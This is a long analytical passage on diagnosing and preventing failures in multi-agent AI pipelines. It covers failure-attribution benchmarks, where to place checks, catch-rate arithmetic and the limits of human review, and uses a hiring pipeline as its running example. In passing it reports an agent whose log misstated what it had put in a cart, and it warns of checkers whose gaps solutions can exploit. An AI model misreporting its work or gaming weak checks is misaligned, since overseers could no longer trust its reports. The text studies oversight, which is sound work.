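A model might contain information about the failing step even when it names the wrong one. To test this, Zheng and colleagues trained linear probes on seven open-weight models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. These probes are simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations at the end of each step to score how likely that step is to be the failing one. On short Who&When runs, the probes identified 37–48% of the failing steps, compared with 11–24% for each model's best prompt. On long runs, the probes identified 18–29%, compared with 4–18% for the best prompts.

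Zheng and colleagues also examined attention heads, the components of a model that determine which parts of the text it draws on. Some heads gave most weight to the failing step, while others had more influence on the step number the model wrote. They connected the two groups so that the step favoured by the first influenced the answer, which raised step accuracy on short runs to 22–38%. They conclude that the models often encode which step failed but do not output it.

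The probes are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because they learned from labelled failures and the prompted models did not. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, trained a classifier that uses only the words and short letter sequences in each step, with no language model. On the 126 short Who&When runs, it found 37% of the failing steps, about as many as the weakest probes. The probes may therefore rely partly on wording that tends to accompany failure, which any classifier could learn from the labels.

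Connecting the heads is better evidence because it changes the model's own answer, but the researchers used labelled runs to choose the heads. Neither experiment shows whether the heads respond to the mistake itself or to something that often occurs with it, such as a particular agent or an early position. The results also come from much smaller models than those with the best scores.

### One label for several causes

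Most benchmarks accept a single step as the right answer, but experts often choose different ones. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts independently examined every step of 289 failed runs and disagreed about the failing steps in up to about 60% of cases. For instance, one expert might think an agent should have searched the web first, while another accepts its decision to start by writing code.

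Agreement was also low for *LongRCA Bench*. When two people labelled the same run, they named the same agent 66% of the time and the same step 40% of the time. In 38% of pairs, their steps were more than 20 apart. Experts later reviewed the disagreements to produce the final labels. First-round labels in *TraceElephant* agreed more closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

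A method that disagrees with the label is therefore not always wrong. In Marta's case, one expert could reasonably name the writer and another the checker, depending on how they define the failing step. Yeonjun In and colleagues found that models matched the experts' various answers well when asked several times. They attribute the earlier poor results to benchmarks that accept only one right answer, but this goes too far, because allowing several guesses and several right answers makes the test easier as well as fairer. Their way of combining labels is still useful because it ranks steps by how many experts blamed them, so an engineer can start with the steps they all blamed.

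### Long traces

The runs in *LongRCA Bench* average 156 steps, and half of them continue for at least 48 steps after the labelled error. In one run, an agent planning a trip recorded the nightly price of a room as the price for two nights. Later agents checked the budget and corrected a different mistake, but left the room price wrong. An investigator looking for the last failed check would find the later work on the budget and might never reach the step where the agent misrecorded the price.

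Zhang, Feng and colleagues propose a method for such runs. A language model summarises the trace in segments, uses the summaries to pick suspicious steps, and retrieves the original text of those steps. It then adds the instruction that the agent had received from an earlier agent, if the trace contains one. If the agent only followed an instruction that already contained the error, the method attributes the error to the instruction.

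With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, this method identified the right step in 24.1% of the runs and the right agent in 51.1%. The best of five other methods identified the right step in 13.2% with the same model. Those five methods scored 30–36% on Who&When, but length may not explain the whole difference, because the two benchmarks contain different tasks and systems.

### New systems

Trained methods can also learn patterns specific to a benchmark. Duan and colleagues compared several trained methods on Who&When Pro, where researchers had planted errors in 6,257 runs, and on 218 natural failures from TraceElephant. One of the methods, from *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026), combines evidence about each step with evidence about the agent that carried it out. The trained methods learned from other runs in the benchmark on which they were tested, while the language model Qwen2.5-14B received only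 a prompt.

| Method | Step accuracy, planted errors | Step accuracy, natural failures |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 31.1% | 8.7% |
| StepFinder | 73.3% | 11.0% |
| ASCon | 77.1% | 18.8% |
| RecordRoute | 88.5% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, prompted | 62.3% | 23.9% |

On natural failures, StepFinder did little better than chance, and the prompted model beat both StepFinder and ASCon. Performance fell partly because the TraceElephant runs are more than four times as long on average and there are far fewer of them to learn from. But RecordRoute still found 87% of the planted errors when Duan and colleagues hid the content words, which suggests that planted errors differ from other steps in form as well as in meaning.

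The choice of test can reverse a comparison. On TracerTraj, a benchmark with automatically generated labels, Jiang and colleagues report a step accuracy of 63% for ASCon, 53% for StepFinder and 33% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger language model. Someone who saw only that test would probably choose a trained method over a prompted one.

A company installing such a tool would usually want it to work on an agent system the tool has never seen. Duan and colleagues tested this by training on seven of the eight agent frameworks in Who&When Pro and testing on the eighth, repeating the process for each framework. RecordRoute's step accuracy across all runs fell from 91% to 49%, slightly below the accuracy of always blaming the last step. When they left out a set of tasks instead of a framework, accuracy was still 82%. A company should therefore label some failures from its own pipeline and test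 the tool on those before relying on it.

### What a trace must contain

For the hiring pipeline, these results suggest recording at least the following.

| Record | Question it can answer about Marta |
|---|---|
| The full input to each stage, including instructions from other agents | Did the writer misread the dates or receive wrong ones? |
| Each output, with its order and the agent or person responsible | Where did "two years" first appear? |
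| Every use of a tool, with its input, result and any error | Did the checker try to open the CV and fail? |
| Each stage's duties, prompts, settings and available tools | Was checking the dates the checker's job? |
| What the recruiter saw and opened | Could the recruiter have noticed the mistake? |

The first four rows closely follow the fields in TraceElephant. Its runs involve no human decision-maker, so the last row is added for pipelines with a recruiter. Filtering stages also need a record of everyone they dropped, which the Barcelona employment agency lacked. That record needs to include each person's score and the cut-off that applied at the time.

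To rerun a stage, the company has to keep the log, the version of the model, the state of the system before the step, and copies of any documents or web pages the agents used, since the originals may change. It also needs to store the input exactly as the agent received it, because a link to Marta's current CV would not show that the text-extraction program had garbled the dates.

Even this record does not show which runs failed. Every benchmark here starts with known failures, but a company would first have to find some of its wrongful rejections, for instance by letting a random sample of rejected applicants through.

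Full records also contain a lot of personal information. The TraceElephant team used public tasks and removed file paths and possible personal identifiers before releasing the data. A hiring company can't rely on public tasks, and removing details may destroy the evidence. If it deleted employment dates from its stored traces to protect applicants, nobody could later tell where Marta's nine years became two.

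## Where along the pipeline should checks go?

A trace helps a company explain a bad decision afterwards, while a check can prevent one, for example by comparing each summary with the CV before the recruiter reads it. But checks take time and money, and a company that checks everything at every stage may spend more than the errors would have cost. Factory engineers had to decide where to put checks long before anyone chained AI models together.

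### The all-or-none rule

In *Out of the Crisis*, the quality-control expert W. Edwards Deming described an all-or-none rule for factories whose suppliers send some defective parts. *Inspecting Supplier Material* (SPC for Excel, 2005) explains that, under certain conditions, the cheapest plan is to inspect either every part or none.

Let p be the share of items with an error, k₁ the cost of checking one item and k₂ the cost of an error that escapes. If the company checks a fraction f of the items and the check catches every error, the average cost per item is

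fk₁ + (1 − f)pk₂.

Each extra item checked costs k₁ and saves pk₂ on average. These amounts don't change as f, the fraction of items checked, rises, so the company minimizes cost by checking everything if the error rate p is above k₁/k₂ and nothing if p is below it. With a $1 check and a cost of $100 per escaped error, the break-even error rate is 1%.

Few checks catch every error. If a check finds a share c of existing errors (its catch rate), checking is worthwhile when the error rate p is above k₁/(ck₂). A catch rate of 75% raises the break-even error rate to 1.33%, and one of 10% raises it to 10%.

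The rule assumes that every item has the same chance of error and that checking one item reveals nothing about the others. AI stages often violate the second assumption. If an update makes the summary agent misread every date in a certain format, checking 20 summaries might reveal the problem, and one repair would fix all the affected summaries. Checking a small sample can then be worthwhile even if checking every summary is not.

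A factory also has to decide where on a production line to inspect. Lindsay and Bishop (1964), in *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort*, treated where to inspect and what share of items to inspect as variables. They showed that the total cost of inspection and scrap is lowest at an extreme point, which in the simplest case means inspecting every item or none at each location. A line with ten possible locations still has 1,024 all-or-nothing plans. Lindsay and Bishop found the cheapest with dynamic programming, which solves the problem stage by stage instead of comparing every complete plan.

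In a factory, an early inspection prevents further work on a defective part, but a late one can catch defects from every earlier station. AI pipelines involve the same trade-off. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (2026), a survey of agent workflows, describes systems that check the format of an output before running later steps that require a lot of computation. Such a check takes little computation, but it cannot catch a false figure that a writing agent adds afterwards.

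### An experiment with four agents

An error in a text can become harder to recognise as later agents rework it, whereas a defective part usually stays recognisable as it moves down a production line. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) measured this effect in a chain of four agents. The first extracts figures from company filings, the second calculates changes and ratios, and the third writes a report of 300 to 500 words. The fourth checks the report for consistency without seeing the filings.

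Singh and Pawar gave the chain 140 financial questions and planted 346 errors in the first agent's output, changing dollar amounts by 15–40% and percentages by 3–12 percentage points. In their example, the first agent gives Boeing's costs as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The second calculates a cost increase from the false figure, the third attributes the increase to supply chain problems, and the fourth approves the report.

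GPT-4o then checked each agent's output for the planted errors by judging the text without access to the correct figures, and a program checked for them by comparing the numbers with reference values.

| Output examined | Caught by GPT-4o | Caught by the program | Caught by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent (extracts) | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Second agent (calculates) | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
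| Third agent (writes) | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Fourth agent (reviews) | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

The largest fall came when the second agent turned raw figures into calculations. Omissions could explain part of the fall, because the percentages are shares of all 346 planted errors, including any that later agents had left out of the text. In a later experiment with a different model and no checks, 97% of the planted errors were present in the first agent's output and 61% in the final report. The first chain probably kept a larger share of its errors, since the program still caught 67% at the end.

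Other models also missed errors in the first agent's output. Llama 3 70B caught 51% and Qwen3.5, the best of the five models tested, caught 87%. The models found false percentages more easily than false dollar amounts, which often remained believable. Without the source, a checker can judge only whether a figure is plausible, and two years' experience is plausible for an accounts clerk.

In the main experiment, all four agents used Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the number-matching program served as the check.

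| | No check | Check at the end | Check at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Error-free reports | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score, out of 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that when a company checks matters more than whether it checks.

### Why the experiment does not settle the question

The end check could flag an error but not correct it, because there was no later agent to receive the correction. It therefore could not reduce the errors in the final report, and the 2.3-point difference from no check is probably chance. A company would normally hold back or repair a report that failed a final check. The program still caught 67% of the errors in the first experiment's final reports, so an end check that could correct errors might have removed many of them.

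The experiment's design also favours the first check, because Singh and Pawar planted every error just before it and none in the later calculations or the report, where the first check could not have caught them.

The three handoff checks caught 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the planted errors. Singh and Pawar multiply the corresponding miss rates to predict how many errors survive:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 10.6%.

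They attribute the difference from the measured 16.2% to rounding and changes of number format. But 23.1% of the errors escaped all three checks, more than twice the predicted share. The first check caught 261 errors, and the other two added only five. The checks mostly missed the same errors, which is unsurprising because all three used the same program. Fewer than 23.1% of the errors survived, presumably because the agents happened to leave out some that no check had flagged.

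The third check was also better than its 10.7% suggests, because few errors remained for it to find. The next table estimates the share of remaining errors that each check caught, assuming the checks flagged only real errors.

| Check | Errors still in the text | Errors flagged | Catch rate among those present |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first agent | 335 | 261 | 78% |
| After the second agent | 243 | 179 | 74% |
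| After the third agent | 85 | 37 | 44% |

Singh and Pawar take the 10.7% as evidence that errors become almost impossible to catch once they are part of a narrative. The 44% suggests a smaller decline, and some of that decline may have occurred because the earlier checks had already removed the easier errors.

Catching an error did not guarantee a repair either. In 87 of the 266 cases, the next agent dropped the false figure without replacing it with the correct one. Singh and Pawar see this as the main reason for the lower quality score. The evaluator also had no access to the correct figures, so it could not reward a report for being accurate.

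### What each check saves

The same catch rates can be used to estimate costs. Suppose 5% of items contain an error when they leave the first agent, each check costs $1, and each escaped error costs $100. Without checks, the average loss is $5 per item.

| Checks | Errors caught | Loss avoided per item | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check | 75.4% | $3.77 | $1 |
| Adding the second and third | 1.5 points more | about $0.08 | $2 more |

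The first check is clearly worth having, but the other two cost far more than they save and would break even only if an escaped error cost about $2,700. If the checks had missed errors independently, the extra two would have caught another 14 percentage points of errors and broken even at about $290 per escaped error. A company that estimated the combined miss rate by multiplying the separate rates could therefore buy checks it does not need.

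This calculation covers only the first agent's errors. Suppose the writer introduces an error into another 3% of items, and a check right after the writer catches 75% of these errors. That check costs $1 per item and saves an average of $2.25, while a check before the writer catches none of them. In Marta's six-step run, the error came from the writer, so only a check after that step could have caught it.

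False alarms and repairs add to the cost. Only one of the 266 flags in Singh and Pawar's experiment was wrong, but checks on less precise material will probably be wrong more often. If a check wrongly flags 5% of sound items and each false alarm takes $20 of staff time, false alarms add $0.95 per item, almost as much as the check itself costs.

### Where a fault does the most damage

In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) advise checking the last step first, which is nearly the opposite of Singh and Pawar's advice. They planted faults at each step of more than 100 agent workflows, reran the later steps and measured how much the final accuracy fell. The faults included changed instructions, missing context and wrong outputs, in proportions taken from earlier research on real failures.

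Faults in the last step did the most damage because no later step could correct them. Faults in the first step did the second most, since a misread instruction can cause errors in every later step, and faults in the middle did the least. Steps that combined several inputs were also more vulnerable. When only some steps can be checked, Ro and colleagues check the last step, then the first, then the middle steps with the most inputs. This produced higher accuracy than spacing the same number of checks evenly or placing them at random.

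The two studies measured different things. Singh and Pawar measured how easily a check catches an early error at different points in the chain, and Ro and colleagues measured how much harm a fault does at each point. A company needs both, and also needs to know how often faults occur. The saving from a check is roughly

error rate × chance the error reaches the outcome × catch rate × cost of a bad outcome.

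For example, an escaped error might cost $100. If an agent spoils 10% of items but later agents repair nine-tenths of the damage, a perfect check after that agent saves $1 per item. If another agent spoils only 3% of items just before the final decision, a perfect check there saves $3 per item.

Ro and colleagues ran their workflows mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, so stronger agents might repair more faults in the middle of a workflow or at different steps. They also found that a single AI check could multiply a step's cost by up to 53 and its running time by up to 29. More expensive checks were not always more accurate, and some made the results worse.

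Ro and colleagues' system starts the next steps while a check is still running and discards their results if the check fails. This cut total running time by up to 49%, but it is safe only if the later steps can be undone.

### Before an action or a loss that cannot be undone

A check cannot prevent a payment or message that has already been sent. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) recommend placing checkpoints before important changes that are hard to reverse, at points of high uncertainty, and before actions that affect people other than the user who delegated the task. They oppose asking for approval at every step because people get tired and start approving requests without reading them.

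Public descriptions of agent systems rarely explain where the checkpoints are. Of 63 papers, technical documents and other sources that Shi and DiFranzo examined, 37 clearly described how the system monitors or records an agent's actions, but only six clearly described where someone or something could stop the agent. Companies may have controls they haven't published.

In the hiring pipeline, a rejection email is hard to take back, so the company could hold all rejections for a day and check those closest to the cut-off, along with a random sample of the rest. At a filtering stage, this check may be the last chance to catch a wrongful rejection.

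Evidence can also disappear while a case is still moving through the pipeline. Singh and Pawar recommend checking just before a step that would make an error harder to verify, such as merging several agents' outputs or saving a claim to an agent's long-term memory. In Marta's run, the checker at step 5 was the last stage with access to the CV. The company could instead attach the original dates to the page and let the recruiter compare them. Singh and Pawar did not test whether such a structured handoff would work as well as their checks.

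An intermediate check can also make a failure easier to diagnose. *VReAct* (2026) describes a design with a separate check for each level of a task's specification, so a rejection shows which level failed. The agent cannot continue until its work passes, and after a fixed number of rejections it stops and reports the failed level. A check that catches few additional errors might still be worth adding if it saves engineers hours of reading traces.

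### Checking only the doubtful cases

The all-or-none rule treats every item alike. If a company can estimate each item's chance of error, it can apply the break-even test to each one. At the costs above and a 75% catch rate, it would check summaries with more than a 1.33% chance of error and skip the others.

In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) present READY, a method that searches for the cheapest oversight policy that meets a reliability target. They tested it on 16 AI systems and 750 hospital cases. One question was whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system output a verdict and a confidence rating. The policy accepted verdicts above a confidence threshold and sent the rest to a human reviewer.

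If c is now the share of verdicts accepted without review, a their accuracy and h the reviewer's accuracy, the reliability of the combined system is

R = ca + (1 − c)h.

Chatrath and colleagues chose each system's threshold on half of the cases, aiming for reliability 5 percentage points above the target, and tested it on the other half. A policy passed only if the lower 95% confidence bound on its reliability reached the target. Across the range of targets, 95% of the policies passed with the extra 5 points and 46% passed without them.

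| System | Accuracy alone | Cases needing review for a 76% target | Accuracy of accepted verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 78% |

The last column follows from the formula and the published reliability figures. The two systems are almost equally accurate on their own, but Sonnet 5's confidence better predicts which of its verdicts are right, so it needs a quarter less review. The same difference could determine how much a company has to spend on checking a screening model.

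Some systems used few distinct confidence values. Gemini 3.1 Pro output only five, and no threshold met the target without sending every case to review. Qwen-3.7-Plus ranked its verdicts by reliability better than any other system, but it still needed review of 62% of cases because its nearest usable threshold far exceeded the target. GLM-5.2 appeared to need review of only 11%, but its policy failed the test, with an estimated reliability of 76.2% and a lower bound of 72.5%.

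No clinicians took part in the reviews. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would resolve 90% of the cases correctly, and the results could change if real reviewers do better or worse. Sonnet 5's policy would still pass if reviewers were right 68% of the time, but GPT-5.4's would need them to be right 81% of the time. The assumption also limits which targets are possible. For a target of 85%, every system needed reviewers to check more than 90% of cases, because the extra 5 points raised the goal to 90%, the reviewers' assumed accuracy.

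The experiment covers only a check at the end of each run, so its results can help decide which cases to check but not which stage to check. READY can also evaluate interventions during a run, but researchers would have to rerun or simulate the system under each policy, because an intervention changes the rest of the run.

### How early a failure becomes visible

*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares what checks can find before, during and after an agent's run. Before the run, only the agent's configuration is available, and the task is to find permissions the agent does not need. The best language-model judge scored 0.695 on a measure that combines missed problems with false alarms, where 1 is perfect. Flagging every permission scored 0.601.

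The methods estimated a run's risk of failure from the part completed so far. Their score is the chance that a failed run is rated riskier than a successful one, so guessing would score 0.5. On 376 runs of coding agents, a method that used the connections between steps scored 0.74 after the first quarter of the run, but a model that used only the size of the run scored 0.79.

Size predicted failure because failed runs in this dataset tended to be shorter, and a quarter of a short run is also short. A live monitor could not use this clue, because the quarter point of a run can't be identified until the run ends. On 660 runs of customer-service agents, no method reached 0.70, the level Zhao and colleagues had set for a useful warning, even when given the whole run.

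Even with a complete record, models miss many errors. On the 126 short Who&When runs, GPT-5.5 identified the decisive step 45% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45% and 50% in repeated tests. These results suggest that a general monitor is a poor substitute for specific checks. Comparing the dates in a summary with those in the CV is much easier than working out from a long trace whether anything has gone wrong.

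### Voting at every step

When one error ruins the whole result, checking every step can be worth the extra work. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with a system called MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that made one mistake per thousand moves would make about a thousand mistakes.

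MAKER gives each move to a separate call to a language model, GPT-4.1 mini. The model receives the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the resulting position. The system collects answers until one is ahead of every other by k votes. If each answer is right with probability p, the answers are independent and only one wrong answer competes with the right one, the right answer wins with probability

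1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With p = 99.9%, requiring a lead of one vote gives almost no chance of completing the puzzle without an error. Requiring a lead of two gives a 35% chance, and three gives 99.9%. MAKER required a lead of three and made every move correctly.

Voting on longer sections would have taken far more computation, because two long answers rarely agree on every move. The expected computation grows exponentially with the number of moves per vote. With one move per vote, the total grows only slightly faster than the number of moves in the task.

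To limit shared mistakes, Meyerson and colleagues discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because such answers were more often wrong. This reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong, although one move still needed 18 rounds of voting.

The puzzle suits this method unusually well because the researchers supplied a winning strategy, every move had one right answer, and the position contained everything the next call needed. Extracting employment dates from a CV has some of these features, but judging whether someone would be a good colleague does not. Voting also would not correct dates that the text-extraction program had already garbled.

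### Scoring steps or scoring outcomes

A check can score the individual steps of a run or only its outcome. Much of the early research on scoring language models' work used math problems. In one approach, called verification, a separate model scores several candidate solutions. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) cites papers from 2021 to 2024 by Cobbe, Uesato, Lightman and their co-authors as examples.

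The system can then pick the solution with the highest score, or add up the scores for each answer and pick the answer with the highest total. Suppose one solution gives the answer 12 and scores 0.9, while two others give 15 and score 0.6 and 0.5. The first method picks 12 and the second picks 15, with a total of 1.1. The 2024 paper builds on the second method because it had performed better in earlier research.

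Outcome scoring needs only a correct final answer for comparison, but the run in which the agent recorded twelve years of experience as six would pass because the recruiter still hired the right person. Step scoring would catch the mistake, but it requires a standard for every step and can penalise a run for an early mistake that a later agent fixed.

Some recent systems use both kinds of score. READY lets a company define success as a correct verdict reached without a serious fault in the process. The survey *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* describes VFlow, which separately scores the syntax, function and hardware performance of its output. The survey also warns that a weak checker can reward solutions that exploit its gaps, and that an expensive one can use up the budget.

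The CatchBench results suggest that language models cannot yet reliably judge steps in open-ended work, since they missed the decisive step about half the time. In hiring, a company could score the steps that have a clear source, such as dates and certificates, and judge the rest by later outcomes.

### Measuring catch rates with planted errors

A company can't calculate a check's catch rate from ordinary records, because they contain the errors the check found but not the ones it missed. It can measure the rate by planting known errors. For example, it might take 200 summaries that staff have verified against the CVs, change the years of experience in 100 of them, and send all 200 through the check. The share of altered summaries that the check flags is its catch rate, and the share of unaltered ones it flags is its false-alarm rate.

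If the check catches 75 of the 100 planted errors, its true catch rate is plausibly between about 66% and 82%. The people doing the check should not know which summaries contain planted errors, and the company has to keep the altered copies out of real hiring decisions.

A company should run all its checks on the same planted errors and record which errors each one catches. Singh and Pawar's first check caught 261 errors, and their second and third together caught only five more, which separate catch rates would not have revealed. The company should also plant errors at each stage where real ones arise, or the test will favour whichever check comes straight after the planted errors.

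The planted errors need to resemble real ones. Singh and Pawar did not test changes below 5%, and their program ignored differences of up to 2%, so it would have missed the smallest errors. Changing nine years of experience to 90 would also be a poor test, because almost any check would catch it.

Planting an error can also leave clues that real errors lack. Zhao and colleagues planted faults in records of agent runs and set five conditions the faults had to meet to count as evidence. One was that a program must not be able to find the faults from traces of the editing alone. In one set of records, a simple program found every fault this way. A second set avoided that problem, but several of its other tests were inconclusive, and nobody had yet confirmed by hand that the faults were realistic. Zhao and colleagues therefore gave neither set any weight in their main results.

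They found a similar clue in one of their six sources of agent configurations. The tool the agent needed always came first in the list, so a rule that flagged every other tool got a perfect score without using the tools' names. Before trusting a planted-error test, a company could check whether an equally crude rule passes it.

A measured catch rate also helps to estimate the true error rate. Suppose a check flags 3% of real summaries, staff confirm that all the flags are correct, and the catch rate is 75%. The true error rate is then about 4% (3%/0.75), well above the 1.33% at which a $1 check starts to save money. If real errors are harder to catch than planted ones, the true rate is even higher.

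## What does a human reviewer at the end add?

A human reviewer is one more stage of the pipeline, and a company can measure the share of errors the reviewer catches, as it can for any other check. Reviewers also overturn some correct results, so that share alone does not show whether a review helps.

The introduce-and-repair model for chains of agents also applies to human review, which can make a strong AI model's results worse. A recruiter who corrects 40% of wrong recommendations and overturns 3% of right ones would reduce a 20% error rate to 14.4% but raise a 5% error rate to 5.85%.

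This may happen quite often. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, cite a review of 106 experiments where, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone.

### What the reviewer inherits

The recruiter in the hiring pipeline receives summaries of 100 of the 1,000 applications. Earlier stages have already rejected the other 900, so the recruiter's catch rate for wrongful rejections at those stages is zero. Even a perfect recruiter would have recovered none of the 120 suitable people whom the CV screen and the test wrongly rejected in the earlier example.

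For the remaining applicants, the recruiter has a summary instead of the evidence. If the recruiter opens one CV in five and spots 90% of the false figures in the matching summaries, they catch only 18% of the false figures overall. At three minutes per comparison, checking all 100 summaries against the CVs would take five hours.

The recruiter may also see a recommendation before forming an opinion. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first judgement one sees. People agree with an AI system's decision more often if they see it before making their own.

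### Hiring with a biased recommendation

*No Thoughts Just AI*, a 2025 study by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, tested how strongly a recommendation can steer a reviewer. In the experiment, 575 people in the United States screened job candidates over four rounds. In each round, they had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was a decoy whose CV described experience for a different job. Anyone who avoided the decoy had to choose two candidates from one group and one from the other.

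Participants saw no recommendations in the first round. In the other rounds, they saw simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased, in random order. A severely biased AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. Wilson and colleagues based the moderate bias on the preferences of three real language models, and reversed those preferences for some participants. The table gives their statistical estimates for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner or construction manager.

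| AI recommendations | AI favours White candidates | Participants choose mostly White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Without recommendations, participants would have chosen mostly non-White candidates in about 51 of 100 rounds. When the AI recommended both White candidates, they did so in about 10 of 100, so the recommendation reversed roughly four in five of those choices. For low-status jobs, participants followed the severely biased AI about 85% of the time.

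It was not unreasonable for any one participant to follow the AI. The four main candidates were equally qualified, so the recommendation worked as a tie-breaker, and each participant saw only one severely biased round. The harm becomes visible only across many decisions. The experiment is good evidence that reviewers pass along a bias they can't easily see, but it doesn't show that they would accept a clearly worse candidate because an AI recommended that candidate.

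The decoy is a better measure of how well participants caught a plain error. They chose it in 345 of 2,300 rounds, or 15%, although the AI never recommended it. Choosing at random would have included it 60% of the time. Wilson and colleagues excluded these rounds and others in which the recommendations had appeared at the wrong rates, leaving 1,526 rounds from 528 people. The results in the table therefore come from the rounds in which participants were paying more attention.

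Distrusting the AI only partly protected participants from its bias. When a severely biased AI favoured non-White candidates for high-status jobs, even participants who rated its recommendations as poor became about 45 percentage points less likely to choose mostly White candidates. Hiring experience made no detectable difference. These comparisons were exploratory, and the participants came from an online panel and were not professional recruiters.

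The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) interprets the gap between 90% and 100% as a sign that awareness of bias is too weak to cancel it. But Wilson and colleagues report what participants thought of the recommendations' quality and importance, not whether they noticed a bias. Some who didn't follow the AI may have preferred another CV.

Some participants took an implicit association test before screening the CVs. This test measures how quickly people pair racial groups with high or low status, and employers use similar tests in bias training. Participants who took it first selected candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job up to 13% more often. However, none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, and the shift appeared in participants' choices generally, so this is weak evidence that the test made anyone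 less likely to follow a biased AI.

### Checking an agent's work

A reviewer of an agent's work often has the opposite problem from the recruiter, a trace with too much to read. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three 12-person studies on Magentic-UI, in which an agent uses a web browser and displays its plan, actions and screenshots.

In the opening study, employees of a large technology company ran three agent tasks at the same time. One of nine attempts to order a pizza ended in an error, as did five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetizers and ten of twelve attempts to work out the savings from annual aquarium passes. In the failed pizza order, the agent's log listed three items as added to the cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart contained only two. These failure rates are for the person and the agent together. They leave out errors that participants noticed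 and corrected, so they don't show how often participants caught the agent's mistakes.

Another 12 people used three kinds of summary to judge whether an agent's finished answer was correct. They found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary organised around the task's specification. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's approach was reasonable. But an agent can carry out a step badly even when its plan is sensible, and the flowchart showed the plan more clearly than it showed such mistakes.

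Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. They report its effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations and adjusted for small samples.

| Measure | Effect of the new interface (Hedges' g) |
|---|---|
| Time to find errors | −0.65 (faster) |
| Accuracy | 0.18 (no meaningful effect) |
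| Confidence in the agent when participants missed an error | 0.85 (higher) |

With only 12 participants, the study could have missed a moderate improvement in accuracy. But a company that judged the interface by its reviewers' speed and confidence would probably conclude that oversight had improved, without good evidence that the reviewers caught more errors.

Professional users take shortcuts too. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who supervise software agents, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. The developers set limits before an agent started, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the result, so much of their oversight happened before there was any output to check. They had trouble reviewing the agents' code, and one shortcut was to treat passing tests as a guarantee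 that it was correct.

A reviewer who looks only at test results can miss serious problems. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) made 500 changes to software projects so that the programs no longer did what their documentation described. Every existing test still passed, so a reviewer relying on the tests would have caught none of the changes. In one example, a program that had scored answers by exact match began accepting answers with a similar meaning, which changed what its scores meant.

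Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. They interviewed developers, most of them from one company, about how they work, but did not measure how many errors the developers miss. Less experienced people may well find the same work harder.

### How oversight can weaken the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the reviewing itself can also lower a reviewer's catch rate over time. Agents produce material faster than people can read it, and people tire of repeated approval requests, as Shi and DiFranzo also warn. Reviewers also get less practice at the work they are supposed to judge, and new employees may never learn to do it.

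The argument goes back to 1983, when Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation. The more of a task a machine handles, the less prepared its operator is to take over, yet the operator has to take over mainly in the difficult cases. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers often train models on human feedback, so careless approvals could reinforce the behaviour that reviewers should have stopped.

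This position paper draws on research into chatbots, coding agents and other kinds of automation. It does not measure how a group of reviewers' catch rate changes over months of supervising agents. Each step in its argument is plausible, but it remains unclear how fast the decline is and whether the remedies stop it. Those remedies include rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue, adding deliberate pauses at important decisions and giving people regular practice without the AI.

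### The death in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the driver's seat to take over if it failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents without assigning legal fault, used the car's records to reconstruct the seconds before the crash. The table follows the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

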